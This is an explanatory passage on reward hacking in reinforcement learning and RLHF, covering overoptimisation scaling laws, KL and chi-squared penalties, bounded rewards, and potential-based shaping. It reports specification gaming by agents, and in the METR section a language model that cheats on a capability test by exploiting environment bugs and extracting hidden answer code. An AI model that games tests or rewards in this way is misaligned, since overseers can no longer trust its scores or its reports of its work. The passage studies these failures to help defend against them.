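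Most measurements of the problem come from language models. The state is a user's prompt, the action is a whole response, and annotators compare pairs of responses. Training a model on the reward learned from these comparisons is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

### How far the true score rises before it falls

The classic measurement is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the true reward. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

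They optimised in two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the language model writes $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. To measure how far either method had moved from the initial policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, they used the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

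The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as the new policy favours responses $y$ that the old one seldom gave. For best-of-$n$ it equals $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so choosing the best of 1,000 responses gives a divergence of only 5.9.

With $d$ as the square root of the divergence, two simple curves fitted the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d).$$

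The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the method and on the reward model. Under the best-of-$n$ formula, the gold score peaks at $d = a/(2b)$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Under the reinforcement learning formula, it peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$ and returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times that distance. The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it still predicted the gold score well when they tested it at $n = 60{,}000$.

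Larger reward models gave higher peak gold scores. In reinforcement learning, the improvement came from a smaller $b$, while $a$ hardly changed with the reward model's size. Gao and colleagues attribute the $b$ term mostly to extremal Goodhart, because the proxy has to score responses unlike those in its training data. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Collecting four times as many comparisons raised the gold score substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons made no difference.

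Gao and colleagues found that a larger policy did not overoptimise more. A policy with 6 billion parameters started better than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from training, but both peaked at nearly the same divergence. This seems to conflict with Pan and colleagues' finding that more capable agents often exploit a proxy more. However, Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes and describe their models as too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately.

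Collecting new judgements during training should delay the fall in the gold score. If a designer splits the distance $d$ into $k$ equal rounds and trains a new reward model before each, the final gold score is higher by $b\,d\log k$ under the formula for reinforcement learning. This gain is calculated, not measured, and it assumes that $a$ and $b$ stay the same in every round.

Because the experiment counts the gold model's choices as right by definition, it also leaves out the error that arises when annotators prefer a response that only looks correct. Real overoptimisation could therefore be worse than these curves suggest.

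*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same pattern in methods that train a policy on people's choices without a separate reward model. The curve used for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods' win rates, with about half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for response length did not remove the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

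Training on a learned reward can make a model much worse. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google, with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. A second language model compared the trained model's responses with those of the original, so a win rate of 50% would mean no change. The proxy reward kept rising, but after one pass through the training data the trained model won only 0.1% of comparisons, adjusted for length, and its responses were more than twice as long.

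### The KL penalty as a prior

The usual defence is a penalty for straying from a reference policy, which in RLHF is normally the model before reinforcement learning, after it has learned to imitate good responses. If $r(y)$ is the reward model's score, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The penalty is an additive encoding of the belief that the reference policy's usual responses are mostly acceptable. To find the best policy, move the reward inside the logarithm:

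$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = -\beta\sum_y \pi(y) \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}.$$

The denominator on the right isn't a probability distribution, because it doesn't add up to 1. Dividing it by its total, $Z$, gives a distribution $\pi^*$, and the objective becomes $\beta\log Z - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. Only the last term depends on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so the best policy is

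$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}.$$

In other words, the best policy is the reference policy with each response reweighted by $e^{r/\beta}$.

Suppose the reward model gives a worthless response a score of 10 and every other response a score of 0. The reference policy gives the bad response with probability 0.0001. With $\beta = 1$, its weight becomes $0.0001 \times e^{10} = 2.2$, against 0.9999 for everything else, so its probability rises to about 69%. With $\beta = 2$, its weight is only $0.0001 \times e^{5} = 0.015$, and its probability is about 1.5%. Raising $\beta$ from 1 to just 1.09 lowers the probability from 69% to 50%, so a small error in choosing $\beta$ can change the result a lot.

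Setting $\beta$ to 2 protects against an error of 10, but an error of 20 brings the bad response's probability back to 69%. The penalty has the same effect when the high score is correct, so a response that deserved its 10 would still appear only 1.5% of the time. The trade-off disappears only for a response with a reference probability of exactly zero, which stays at zero whatever its score. That would be a structural limit, but language models normally give every possible response some small probability.

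Experiments have produced different results on how much the penalty helps. Gao and colleagues found that it had much the same effect as stopping early. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, not on the weight of the penalty, though they warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. When Fu and colleagues raised the weight from 0.01 to 0.1, the proxy reward fell and the win rate improved. The two findings are compatible, since a heavier penalty helps a policy that would otherwise have gone past the peak gold score, even if it doesn't raise that peak.

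The penalty also requires a good reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* deals with cases where the only available reference performs poorly. People compare the reference policy's behaviour with that of a policy trained on the proxy, and the method learns a correction from their comparisons. Like the penalty, the correction is added to the proxy, but it is based on new judgements of the behaviour that training produced.

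### When large errors are not rare enough

In the example, the bad response was rare and only moderately overrated. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, examine what happens when a few responses have enormous errors. They write the score as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true value and $X$ is the error. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if $P(X > x)$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential as $x$ grows, meaning that $e^{tx}\,P(X > x) \to \infty$ for every $t > 0$.

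Kwa and colleagues prove that if the score is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, then for any target score and any positive limit on KL divergence, some policy has an expected score above the target and a divergence below the limit. The construction makes extremely high scores slightly more likely. For example, suppose the chance of a score above $x$ is $1/x^3$ under the reference policy. Raising the chance of a score above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1% adds at least 10 to the expected score and gives a divergence of 0.15. Raising the chance of a score above a million to 1 in 100,000 also adds at least 10, but gives a divergence of only 0.0003. If the chance of a score above $x$ were $e^{-x}$, each change would give a divergence of about 10.

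If the true value $V$ is light-tailed, a policy this close to the reference can hardly improve it, so the proxy score grows without limit while the true value stays about where it began. A hard cap on the divergence, which is a structural limit, doesn't rule out these policies either, because their divergence is almost zero. In the reweighting formula, $Z$ is infinite for every $\beta$, so no best policy exists.

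They also have a favourable result. Reducing $\beta$ towards zero raises the expected true value without limit if the error and the true value are independent and both light-tailed, the true value has no upper limit, and the score has a continuous distribution. The unfavourable result doesn't require independence.

The bad result proves that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that training raises both the score and the divergence, which could still improve the true value. They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Most of the score distributions looked approximately normal, which is light-tailed, though one test of the larger model on random text was ambiguous. They then searched for text that the larger model would score too highly, but found none that would raise the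 average score efficiently. Using the best result 1% of the time would produce a divergence of 13.35 and raise the average score by less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, so it couldn't rule out rarer errors.

But if these reward models are light-tailed, why did Gao and colleagues see the gold score fall? Kwa and colleagues think the likely reason is that errors are not independent of true value. They give an example where the true value has a standard normal distribution. The error is zero except when the true value lies between −1 and 1, where it is normal with a standard deviation of 2. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every true value. But the highest scores nearly all come from mediocre responses with large errors, so selecting ever higher scores never takes the average true value far. (The paper gives its limit as 0. It is actually 1, because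 values near the top of the range need slightly less luck, but it doesn't keep growing in either case.)

### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

Designers rarely know the tail of a reward model's error distribution, but they may be able to estimate how well the model agrees with careful judgements of ordinary behaviour. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, build on this agreement. They call a proxy *$\rho$-correlated* (writing $r$ for $\rho$) if its correlation with the true reward is $\rho > 0$ over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Elsewhere, the two rewards can differ by any amount. Reward hacking, in their less strict sense, occurs when true reward falls below the reference policy's.

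One of their tests is a traffic simulator where a few self-driving cars share a road with human drivers. The proxy is average speed, and the true reward depends on commuting time. The two are closely related when people drive normally, but a policy trained on average speed parks cars on the on-ramps. Traffic on the highway then moves freely, while the drivers behind the parked cars wait indefinitely.

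Laidlaw and colleagues prove a bound on how much such a proxy can mislead. Rescale both rewards so that, under the reference policy, each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and call them $P$ (proxy) and $T$ (true). Then $P = \rho T + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,W$, where $W$ is an error with variance 1 that is uncorrelated with $T$. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits how far a new policy can raise the average of $W$. The limit is $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, where

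$$\chi^2 = \sum_{s,a} \frac{\eta^{\pi}(s,a)^2}{\eta^{\text{ref}}(s,a)} - 1$$

is the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' occupancy measures, scaled to add up to 1. Rearranging gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[T] \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\Big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[P] - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\Big).$$

For example, suppose $\rho = 0.8$ and a new policy raises the proxy by one standard deviation. If $\chi^2 = 1$, the true reward must rise by at least 0.5 standard deviations. If $\chi^2 = 4$, the lower bound falls to −0.25 standard deviations, so the policy could be worse than the reference.

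The bound suggests maximising the proxy minus a multiple of $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, which differs from the usual KL penalty in two ways. First, the chi-squared divergence grows much faster when a policy does things the reference rarely did. If the robot always takes an action that the reference chose 10% of the time, the KL divergence is 2.3 and $\chi^2$ is 9. If the reference chose it 0.1% of the time, the values are 6.9 and 999. The policy that made scores above 1,000 more common had a KL divergence of 0.15 but a $\chi^2$ of about 100,000.

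The other change is to compare occupancy measures instead of the actions chosen in each state, because small changes in action can add up. In a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes, the proxy puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the reference in its actions, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. A penalty on actions stays small in this case, while a penalty on occupancy is large because the reference policy seldom let glucose get there. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on actions alone can guarantee an improvement in true reward.

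They trained policies in four simulated environments. In one, a robot waters tomatoes, and the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler that makes every plant look watered. The table gives the median true reward over five runs (higher is better), with traffic and glucose in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
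| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared penalty on state-action occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

Both penalties prevented the collapse, but only the occupancy penalty clearly improved on the reference policy for glucose and the pandemic. In traffic, though, an occupancy penalty using chi-squared divergence on states alone scored −2.18, worse than the penalty on actions. The table also overstates how well every penalty would work in practice, because the researchers report results for the weight that worked best on the true reward, which a designer normally can't see.

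In ordinary RLHF, each episode is a single response, so the distinction between actions and occupancy disappears. In that setting, the chi-squared penalty scored slightly higher than the KL penalty, 16.94 against 16.81. The reference policy scored 16.37, and training with no penalty scored 9.16. The distinction should matter more for language models that hold long conversations or use tools, because each response changes what happens next.

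### Planning for the worst correlated reward

Laidlaw and colleagues optimise one proxy and subtract a penalty. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, instead consider every reward function that has the assumed correlation with the proxy, and choose the policy that does best under the least favourable one. The problem reduces to maximising

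$$\rho\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[P] - \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - \mathbb{E}_\pi[P]^2}.$$

The subtraction inside the square root makes this guarantee less pessimistic. Part of the change in occupancy raised the proxy, and that part cannot also exploit an error uncorrelated with the proxy. In the example with $\rho = 0.8$ and $\chi^2 = 1$, the guaranteed gain rises from 0.5 to 0.8. When $\chi^2 = 4$, the two guarantees are almost the same.

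The correlation $\rho$ is the cosine of an angle $\theta$, so this is close to the approach of Karwowski and colleagues, who planned for the worst true reward within an angle $\theta$ of the proxy. The weight of the penalty here, relative to the proxy term, is $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}/\rho = \tan\theta$.

Liu and colleagues report better worst-case returns than the earlier occupancy method, with competitive true reward. The improvement in worst-case returns is partly expected, because their method optimises them directly, but some of it also came from better estimation. Both methods train a second network to estimate how the two occupancy measures differ. The earlier work had undertrained this network, so the resulting policies still visited states that the reference never reached. Training the network for longer made the earlier method more robust too.

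A designer must still choose $\rho$. Liu and colleagues tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case return, which doesn't require looking at the true reward. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose. If the real correlation is lower than the chosen $\rho$, the true reward lies outside the set and the guarantee no longer applies.

They also tested a version that uses more prior knowledge. The designer lists the features that matter, such as speed and the distance between cars, and the method considers only rewards that are weighted sums of these features, with no negative weights. This restriction is structural because it excludes worst cases that no designer would want. This version gave the best worst-case results within that family of rewards. But its performance declined when they evaluated it with features missing from the list, while the general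 version lost very little.

### Putting a ceiling on the score

A simpler approach is to limit how much reward any response can earn. Fu and colleagues replace the reward model's score with

$$r_{\text{bounded}}(y) = \sigma\big(r(y) - r(y_{\text{ref}})\big),$$

where $y_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference response to the same prompt. This is the Bradley-Terry probability that the reward model prefers the new response, so it always lies between 0 and 1. It rises fastest where training starts and then levels off. A good response that scores 3 points above the reference earns 0.953, and an overrated one that scores 10 points above earns 0.99995. Moving from the good response to the overrated one used to gain 7 points and now gains less than 0.05.

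With this change, the Gemma model's win rate rose from 0.1% to 70.8%. Rescaling scores by their running minimum and maximum gave 67.0%, and averaging the weights of several reward models gave 60.7%. A reward model with separate outputs for length and quality gave 0%, as did clipping scores to within one standard deviation of the mean. Clipping also bounds the reward, so bounding the reward alone isn't enough.

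The ceiling is structural, but its effect still depends on the additive KL penalty. The earlier response, which has probability 0.0001 and which the model overrates by 10, gets a reward of 1.0 after the transformation, while the others get 0.5. With $\beta = 1$, its probability barely changes, but with $\beta = 0.05$ it is back at 69%.

Part of the improvement may come from more stable training rather than a better reward. PPO uses a second network, called a critic, to predict future reward, and extreme scores make this prediction harder. The benefit was smaller with GRPO, an algorithm that has no critic. Limiting the reward can also discard information that matters. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent that would treat a large loss and a ruinous one the same if both fell below the lower limit.

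### Gaming a test

A capability test can fail much as a reward can, because it counts a passing score as a solved task. In June, METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI models, reported on a test of the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. METR says a model is cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up.

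The estimated time horizon depends mostly on how METR scores these attempts. METR usually counts them as failures, which gives about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Discarding them gives 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours), and counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement of the model's capabilities.

This is evidence that a current model games an evaluation, but it doesn't show that training caused the behavior. METR was testing capabilities, not alignment, and believes that prompts and task wording can also affect how often a model cheats. Training may have rewarded similar exploits, or the instructions may not have made clear what was allowed. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to train comparable models on different rewards and give them the same tasks with the same instructions.

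## When does adding a bonus to the reward change the best policy?

In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. To speed up learning, they gave it a bonus for riding towards the goal but no penalty for riding away from it. The agent learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. It collected the bonus on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and received no penalty on the way back.

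In a 2016 talk on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, by Ng, Harada and Russell, Toryn Klassen illustrated the problem with four positions in a row and a goal just past the last one. Each move gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. Suppose the designer adds a bonus of 3 to every forward move. A forward move then gives 2 and a backward move still gives −1, so the agent gains 1 from each pair and can gain more by moving back and forth than by reaching the goal. The best policy changes when the bonus exceeds 2. With a bonus of 1.9, for example, the same two moves would lose 0.1, and going straight to the goal would still be best.

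### The weight at which the best policy jumps

Expected return is linear in the occupancy measure, which explains why the change is so sudden. If a designer adds a bonus $F$ with weight $w$ to a reward $R$, the return of a policy becomes

$$\eta^{\pi} \cdot (R + wF) = J_R(\pi) + w\,J_F(\pi).$$

Raising $w$ tilts the objective towards $F$. The best policy stays at the same corner of the polytope until some other corner overtakes it. If policy $A$ is best without the bonus and policy $B$ collects more of the bonus, then $B$ overtakes $A$ at

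$$w^* = \frac{J_R(A) - J_R(B)}{J_F(B) - J_F(A)}.$$

Below the lowest such weight, the bonus has no effect on the best policy. Just above it, the best policy can be completely different.

For example, suppose the delivery robot works an endless round of $L$ steps. Once per round it delivers a parcel, which earns a true reward of $M$. To get there it has to spend one step in the lift, which has a true reward of −1 because the robot holds up other people. Every other step earns 0. The company knows that the robot needs the lift, so it changes the proxy to pay $b$ for each step spent there. A robot that keeps delivering earns an average of $(M+b)/L$ per step on the proxy, while one that stays in the lift earns $b$. Staying is better when

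$$b > \frac{M+b}{L}, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad b > \frac{M}{L-1}.$$

With $M = 20$ and $L = 101$, the critical value of $b$ is 0.2, which is 1% of the reward for a delivery. The bonus itself is then 1.2, because it must also cancel the true reward of −1. At $b = 0.19$, delivering earns 0.1999 per step and staying earns 0.19, so the best policy is to deliver parcels, and its true reward averages 0.19. At $b = 0.21$, delivering earns 0.2001 and staying earns 0.21, so the best policy is to stay in the lift, and its true reward averages −1.

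Compromising between the two extremes doesn't get the robot a higher average proxy reward either. If it spends an average of $k$ steps in the lift on each round, that average is $(20 + bk)/(100 + k)$. As $k$ grows, this falls if $b$ is below 0.2, rises if $b$ is above 0.2, and stays the same if $b$ is exactly 0.2, in which case all the policies tie.

The critical value is low because $b$ only has to exceed the average reward per step over a whole round, not the 20 for a delivery. If a round took only 3 steps, $b$ would have to exceed 10 before the robot stopped delivering.

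### Means rewarded as if they were ends

The lift example simplifies one by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*. They distinguish *terminal goals*, which a person wants for their own sake, from *instrumental goals*, which are means to something else. Delivering the parcel is a terminal goal and reaching the lift is an instrumental one.

Their environment has three states, with true rewards of 0 for a common state, −1 for the instrumental goal and $M$ for the terminal goal. In the first two, the agent can move or stay. A move from the common state succeeds only with probability $\epsilon$. After reaching the terminal goal, the agent returns to the common state. A round therefore takes $2 + 1/\epsilon$ steps on average. With $\epsilon = 1/99$, this is 101 steps, and the critical value for the instrumental goal is again $M/100$.

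Their definition of the mistake uses the *relative value* $V_*(s)$ of a state, which is the total future reward above the long-run average that the best policy can expect from that state onwards. With $M = 20$ and $\epsilon = 1/99$, if the value of the common state is set to 0, then the instrumental goal has a value of 18.6 and the terminal goal has a value of 19.8. The instrumental goal has a high value even though its reward is −1, because the terminal goal is one step away. A proxy $\hat{r}$ *conflates* reward and value to degree $\beta$ if, for some positive scale $c$ and constant $k$,

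$$c\,\hat{r} + k = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta\,V_*, \qquad 0 < \beta \le 1.$$

In the example, the instrumental goal's proxy reward is $-1 + 19.6\beta$, which exceeds the critical value once $\beta$ passes about 0.061. A proxy that is 94% true reward and 6% value is therefore safe, but raising the value share to 7% gives the worst possible average, −1.

Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of conflation, however slight, leads to this worst case if $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ is small enough. Their proof uses the conditions $\epsilon < \beta/3$ and $M > 9/\beta^2$, which are stricter than necessary. For $\beta = 0.1$, they require $M$ above 900, although $M = 20$ is enough when $\epsilon = 1/99$.

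The theorem covers only the three-state environment, but Marklund and colleagues expect similar failures wherever high-reward states are hard to revisit and some easily revisited states have a high value but a reward well below average. Their hypothetical example is an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask patients to resist a compulsion for a minute at first, then for longer. If the proxy rewards each short success, an AI therapist that keeps asking for one minute can collect the reward forever, while one that cures the patient stops collecting it when the patient leaves.

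### How preference learning can produce the mistake

Marklund and colleagues show that the usual way of fitting a reward to people's choices can produce the bonus without a designer writing it by hand. This can happen even if the choices are sensible and the data are unlimited.

Suppose an annotator compares two short recordings of the robot. Both start in the corridor, but one ends in the lift and the other back in the corridor. The annotator picks the one that ends in the lift, because a parcel is about to arrive. The researchers model people as judging a recording by its rewards plus the value of its final state. The standard learning method assumes that people add up only the rewards, so it can fit this choice only by giving the lift itself a high reward.

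The proof uses comparisons between single steps from the same state. The annotator prefers ending in $s$ to ending in $s'$ with probability $\sigma(V_*(s) - V_*(s'))$, and the learned reward predicts $\sigma(\hat{r}(s) - \hat{r}(s'))$. With unlimited data, the loss is lowest when these probabilities match, so differences in learned reward equal differences in value. If a chain of comparisons links every pair of states, the learned reward equals $V_*$ plus a constant, which is conflation to degree 1.

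In the three-state environment, optimising this learned reward gives an average of −1 whenever $M > (1+\epsilon+\epsilon^2)/(1-\epsilon^2)$. For $\epsilon = 1/99$, the threshold is about 1.01. The terminal goal is worth pursuing only if $M > 1$, so the learned reward fails in nearly every case where the goal is worth pursuing. More comparisons of the same kind can't correct this, because the assumption about what people's choices mean is wrong.

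The result relies on annotators knowing the best policy's values and on recordings that last one step. Marklund and colleagues say that longer recordings lead to a mixture of reward and value instead. They also think their definition of conflation is probably too strict for real learned rewards, which are unlikely to be an exact weighted sum of reward and value.

Some evidence comes from Atari games, where Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on learned rewards in 2018. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent has to climb a ladder to get a key. The learned reward was high at the top of the ladder, and the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. In *Private Eye*, the agent kept moving left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding instead of jumping up to catch him. These cases fit the theory, but we can't tell from them how often value gets mixed into a learned reward or how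 much of it is needed to cause problems in a large environment.

### Bonuses that cancel along every path

The bicycle agent could profit from circling because it gained a bonus for approaching the goal without losing anything for moving away. In 1999, Ng and colleagues gave a general way to make the gains and losses cancel. The designer assigns a number $\Phi(s)$, called a potential, to every state and adds to the reward for each move from $s$ to $s'$

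$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

In Klassen's version of the bicycle problem, the four positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and there is no discounting. With the bonus, a forward move earns −1 + 3 = 2 and a backward move earns −1 − 3 = −4. The two moves together earn −2, the same as without the bonus.

The theorem says that, in a discounted MDP, adding a potential-based bonus leaves the set of best policies unchanged. To prove it, add up the discounted bonuses along any trajectory:

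$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

Every potential in between appears twice, once with a plus sign when the agent arrives and once with a minus sign when it leaves. If the potential is bounded and $\gamma < 1$, the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ shrinks to zero as $T$ grows, leaving only $-\Phi(s_0)$. The agent's actions cannot change where it started, so the expected return of every policy changes by the same amount:

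$$J_{R+F}(\pi) = J_R(\pi) - \mathbb{E}[\Phi(s_0)].$$

The bonus therefore preserves the ranking of all policies, including which one is best, and a nearly optimal policy falls short of the optimum by the same amount as before. Geometrically, a potential-based bonus changes the objective only in a direction perpendicular to the polytope of occupancy measures, so no weight on the bonus, however large, can change which corner is optimal.

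The company can now safely give its hint about the lift. Let the lift have a potential of 10 and every other state a potential of 0, with $\gamma = 0.99$. Entering the lift earns a bonus of 9.9, each further step there loses 0.1, and leaving loses 10. Discounted back to the moment of entry, the losses total 9.9 whether the robot leaves on the next step or stays forever. They cancel the 9.9 earned on entry, so the bonus gives the robot no reason to stay.

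With a negative potential, the signs reverse. If the lift has a potential of −10, entering it loses 9.9 and each further step inside earns the robot 0.1. It still can't gain by staying, because leaving would earn 10 immediately, which is worth as much as all the later bonuses for staying combined.

What should the potential be? Klassen points out that choosing the best policy's value function, $V_*$, makes learning easy. For the discounted problem, this is the expected return of the best policy from each state. The expected shaped reward of an action is then

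$$\mathbb{E}\big[r + \gamma V_*(s')\big] - V_*(s) = Q_*(s,a) - V_*(s),$$

where $Q_*(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ and then following the best policy. This difference, called the advantage, is zero for the best actions and negative for all others, so the agent only has to look one step ahead. Value therefore makes a dangerous reward but an ideal potential. When annotators' choices reflect value, treating the learned function as a potential would avoid the trap in the lift, although the designer would then need a separate reward for the delivery.

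In practice, the designer has to estimate the value function. Ng and colleagues tested this on a grid where each step gives a reward of −1 and an attempted move succeeds 80% of the time. They estimated the number of steps left by dividing the distance to the goal by 0.8, then used the negative of that number as the potential. An inaccurate estimate doesn't change the best policy, but a good one is more useful.

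Errors in a learned advantage are more serious because they need not have the form of a potential, so they may not cancel. Marklund and colleagues report that W. Bradley Knox and colleagues found in 2024 that using the exact advantage as a reward preserves the best policies, but that agents trained on a learned approximation did poorly in several environments.

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes the theorem's converse as a claim about bonuses that must be safe without further assumptions about the environment or its reward. Only potential-based bonuses meet this requirement, apart from rescaling the reward by a positive factor and adding a constant. A different bonus can still be harmless in a particular environment. For instance, a bonus of 0.19 in the lift changes nothing when a round takes 101 steps, but it would keep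 the robot there if a round took 201 steps, because the critical value would then be 0.1.

### A head start in learning

If the bonus doesn't change which policy is best, how can it help? Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, a note that first appeared in 2003, proves that it does the same job as a choice of starting values. The proof concerns Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table of estimates $Q(s,a)$ of the future return from each action in each state. After each move, the algorithm shifts the estimate by a fraction $\alpha$ of the error

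$$\delta = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a).$$

Suppose two learners go through the same experiences. The first receives the potential-based bonus and starts with the table $Q_0(s,a)$. The second receives no bonus but starts with $Q_0(s,a) + \Phi(s)$. The second learner's higher starting values add $\gamma\Phi(s')$ to its error through the next state's estimate and subtract $\Phi(s)$ through the current state's. These terms sum to the bonus that the first learner receives, so the two errors are equal. Both tables then change by the same amount, so the same argument applies to every later move.

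Suppose both robots step from the corridor into the lift for the first time, with a reward of 0. The robot with the bonus started with every estimate at 0, so its error is 0 + 9.9 + 0 − 0 = 9.9. The other robot started with an estimate of 10 for every action in the lift, so its error is 0 + 0.99 × 10 − 0 = 9.9. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, each robot raises its estimate for entering the lift by 4.95.

The tables always differ by $\Phi(s)$, but this difference is the same for every action in a state. The two learners therefore behave identically if they choose actions by comparing estimates within a state, as most reinforcement learning methods do. Wiewiora recommends that designers with a finite table set the starting values and leave the reward unchanged. A potential may still be useful when the states are continuous and there is no table to fill in.

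This makes potential-based shaping an unusual kind of additive encoding. It adds a term to the reward, but the best policy stays the same whether the hint is right or wrong. The hint can still change how long learning takes. Wiewiora notes that, when starting values are too low, an agent may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to find the goal even once. In deterministic environments with optimistic starting values, the time is only polynomial. A misleading potential can therefore make learning very slow in practice.

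### Episodes that end

The proof requires the discounted final potential to approach zero, but in many training runs, episodes end at a goal or a time limit. Grześ (2017) points out in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* that an episode ending after $N$ steps leaves a term $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ in the return. The agent's actions affect the final state $s_N$, so this term can change the best policy.

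His example has two places where an episode can end. Entering the first earns a reward of 0 and entering the second earns 100, so the agent should prefer the second. If the first has a potential of 1,000, the second 10, and the state before them 0, then with the bonus, entering the first earns $1{,}000\gamma$ and entering the second earns $100 + 10\gamma$. The agent wrongly prefers the first for any $\gamma$ above 10/99, or about 0.1.

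Time limits can cause the same problem even without special goal states. If the delivery robot's episodes stop after 200 steps, a robot that is in the lift at the end keeps a bonus of $0.99^{200} \times 10$, or about 1.3, so it is rewarded for being there when time runs out.

Grześ sets the potential to zero in whatever state an episode ends, so the last move cancels all the potential the agent has built up. The same state can keep its usual potential in episodes that continue past it. Grześ had earlier proposed withholding the bonus on the last move, but that isn't enough because it leaves the potential of the second-to-last state in the return.

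### Advice about actions, and potentials that change

A designer may want to give a hint about an action instead of a state, such as "wait for people to pass". A potential $\Phi(s,a)$ can depend on the action too, but then the bonus lowers the estimated return of different actions by different amounts. Suppose the true expected return is 1.0 for waiting and 0.8 for brushing past. If the company sets the potential to 0.5 for waiting and 0 for brushing past, the learned values become 0.5 and 0.8. A robot that picks the higher learned value will brush past, against the advice, so it has to add the potentials back before choosing.

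Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, found an error of this kind in a method published in 2015. The method learns a potential during training from any advice that an expert can express as a reward. Its creators claimed that no correction was needed if the potential started at zero. Behboudian and colleagues show that the agent must correct for the current potential, not the initial one.

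The researchers tested the method on a grid of four squares with an expert who rewarded moves away from the goal. The agent never settled on the best policy, even when they made it explore more. With the right correction, it did find the best policy, but then good advice made it slower to do so than an agent with no advice. The potential had kept changing since the agent received its earlier bonuses, so adding the latest potential back discouraged the moves that the expert had recommended.

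Behboudian and colleagues therefore propose leaving the reward unchanged. Their agent learns the value of the expert's advice separately and uses it to bias its choice of actions, with a weight that falls to zero during training. In the small grid, this agent overcame the bad advice. Good advice sped up learning there and in two larger tasks. But the researchers chose the fading rates that performed best, and in the small grid they faded bad advice ten times as fast as good advice. A designer who doesn't know whether the advice is good can't make that choice in advance.

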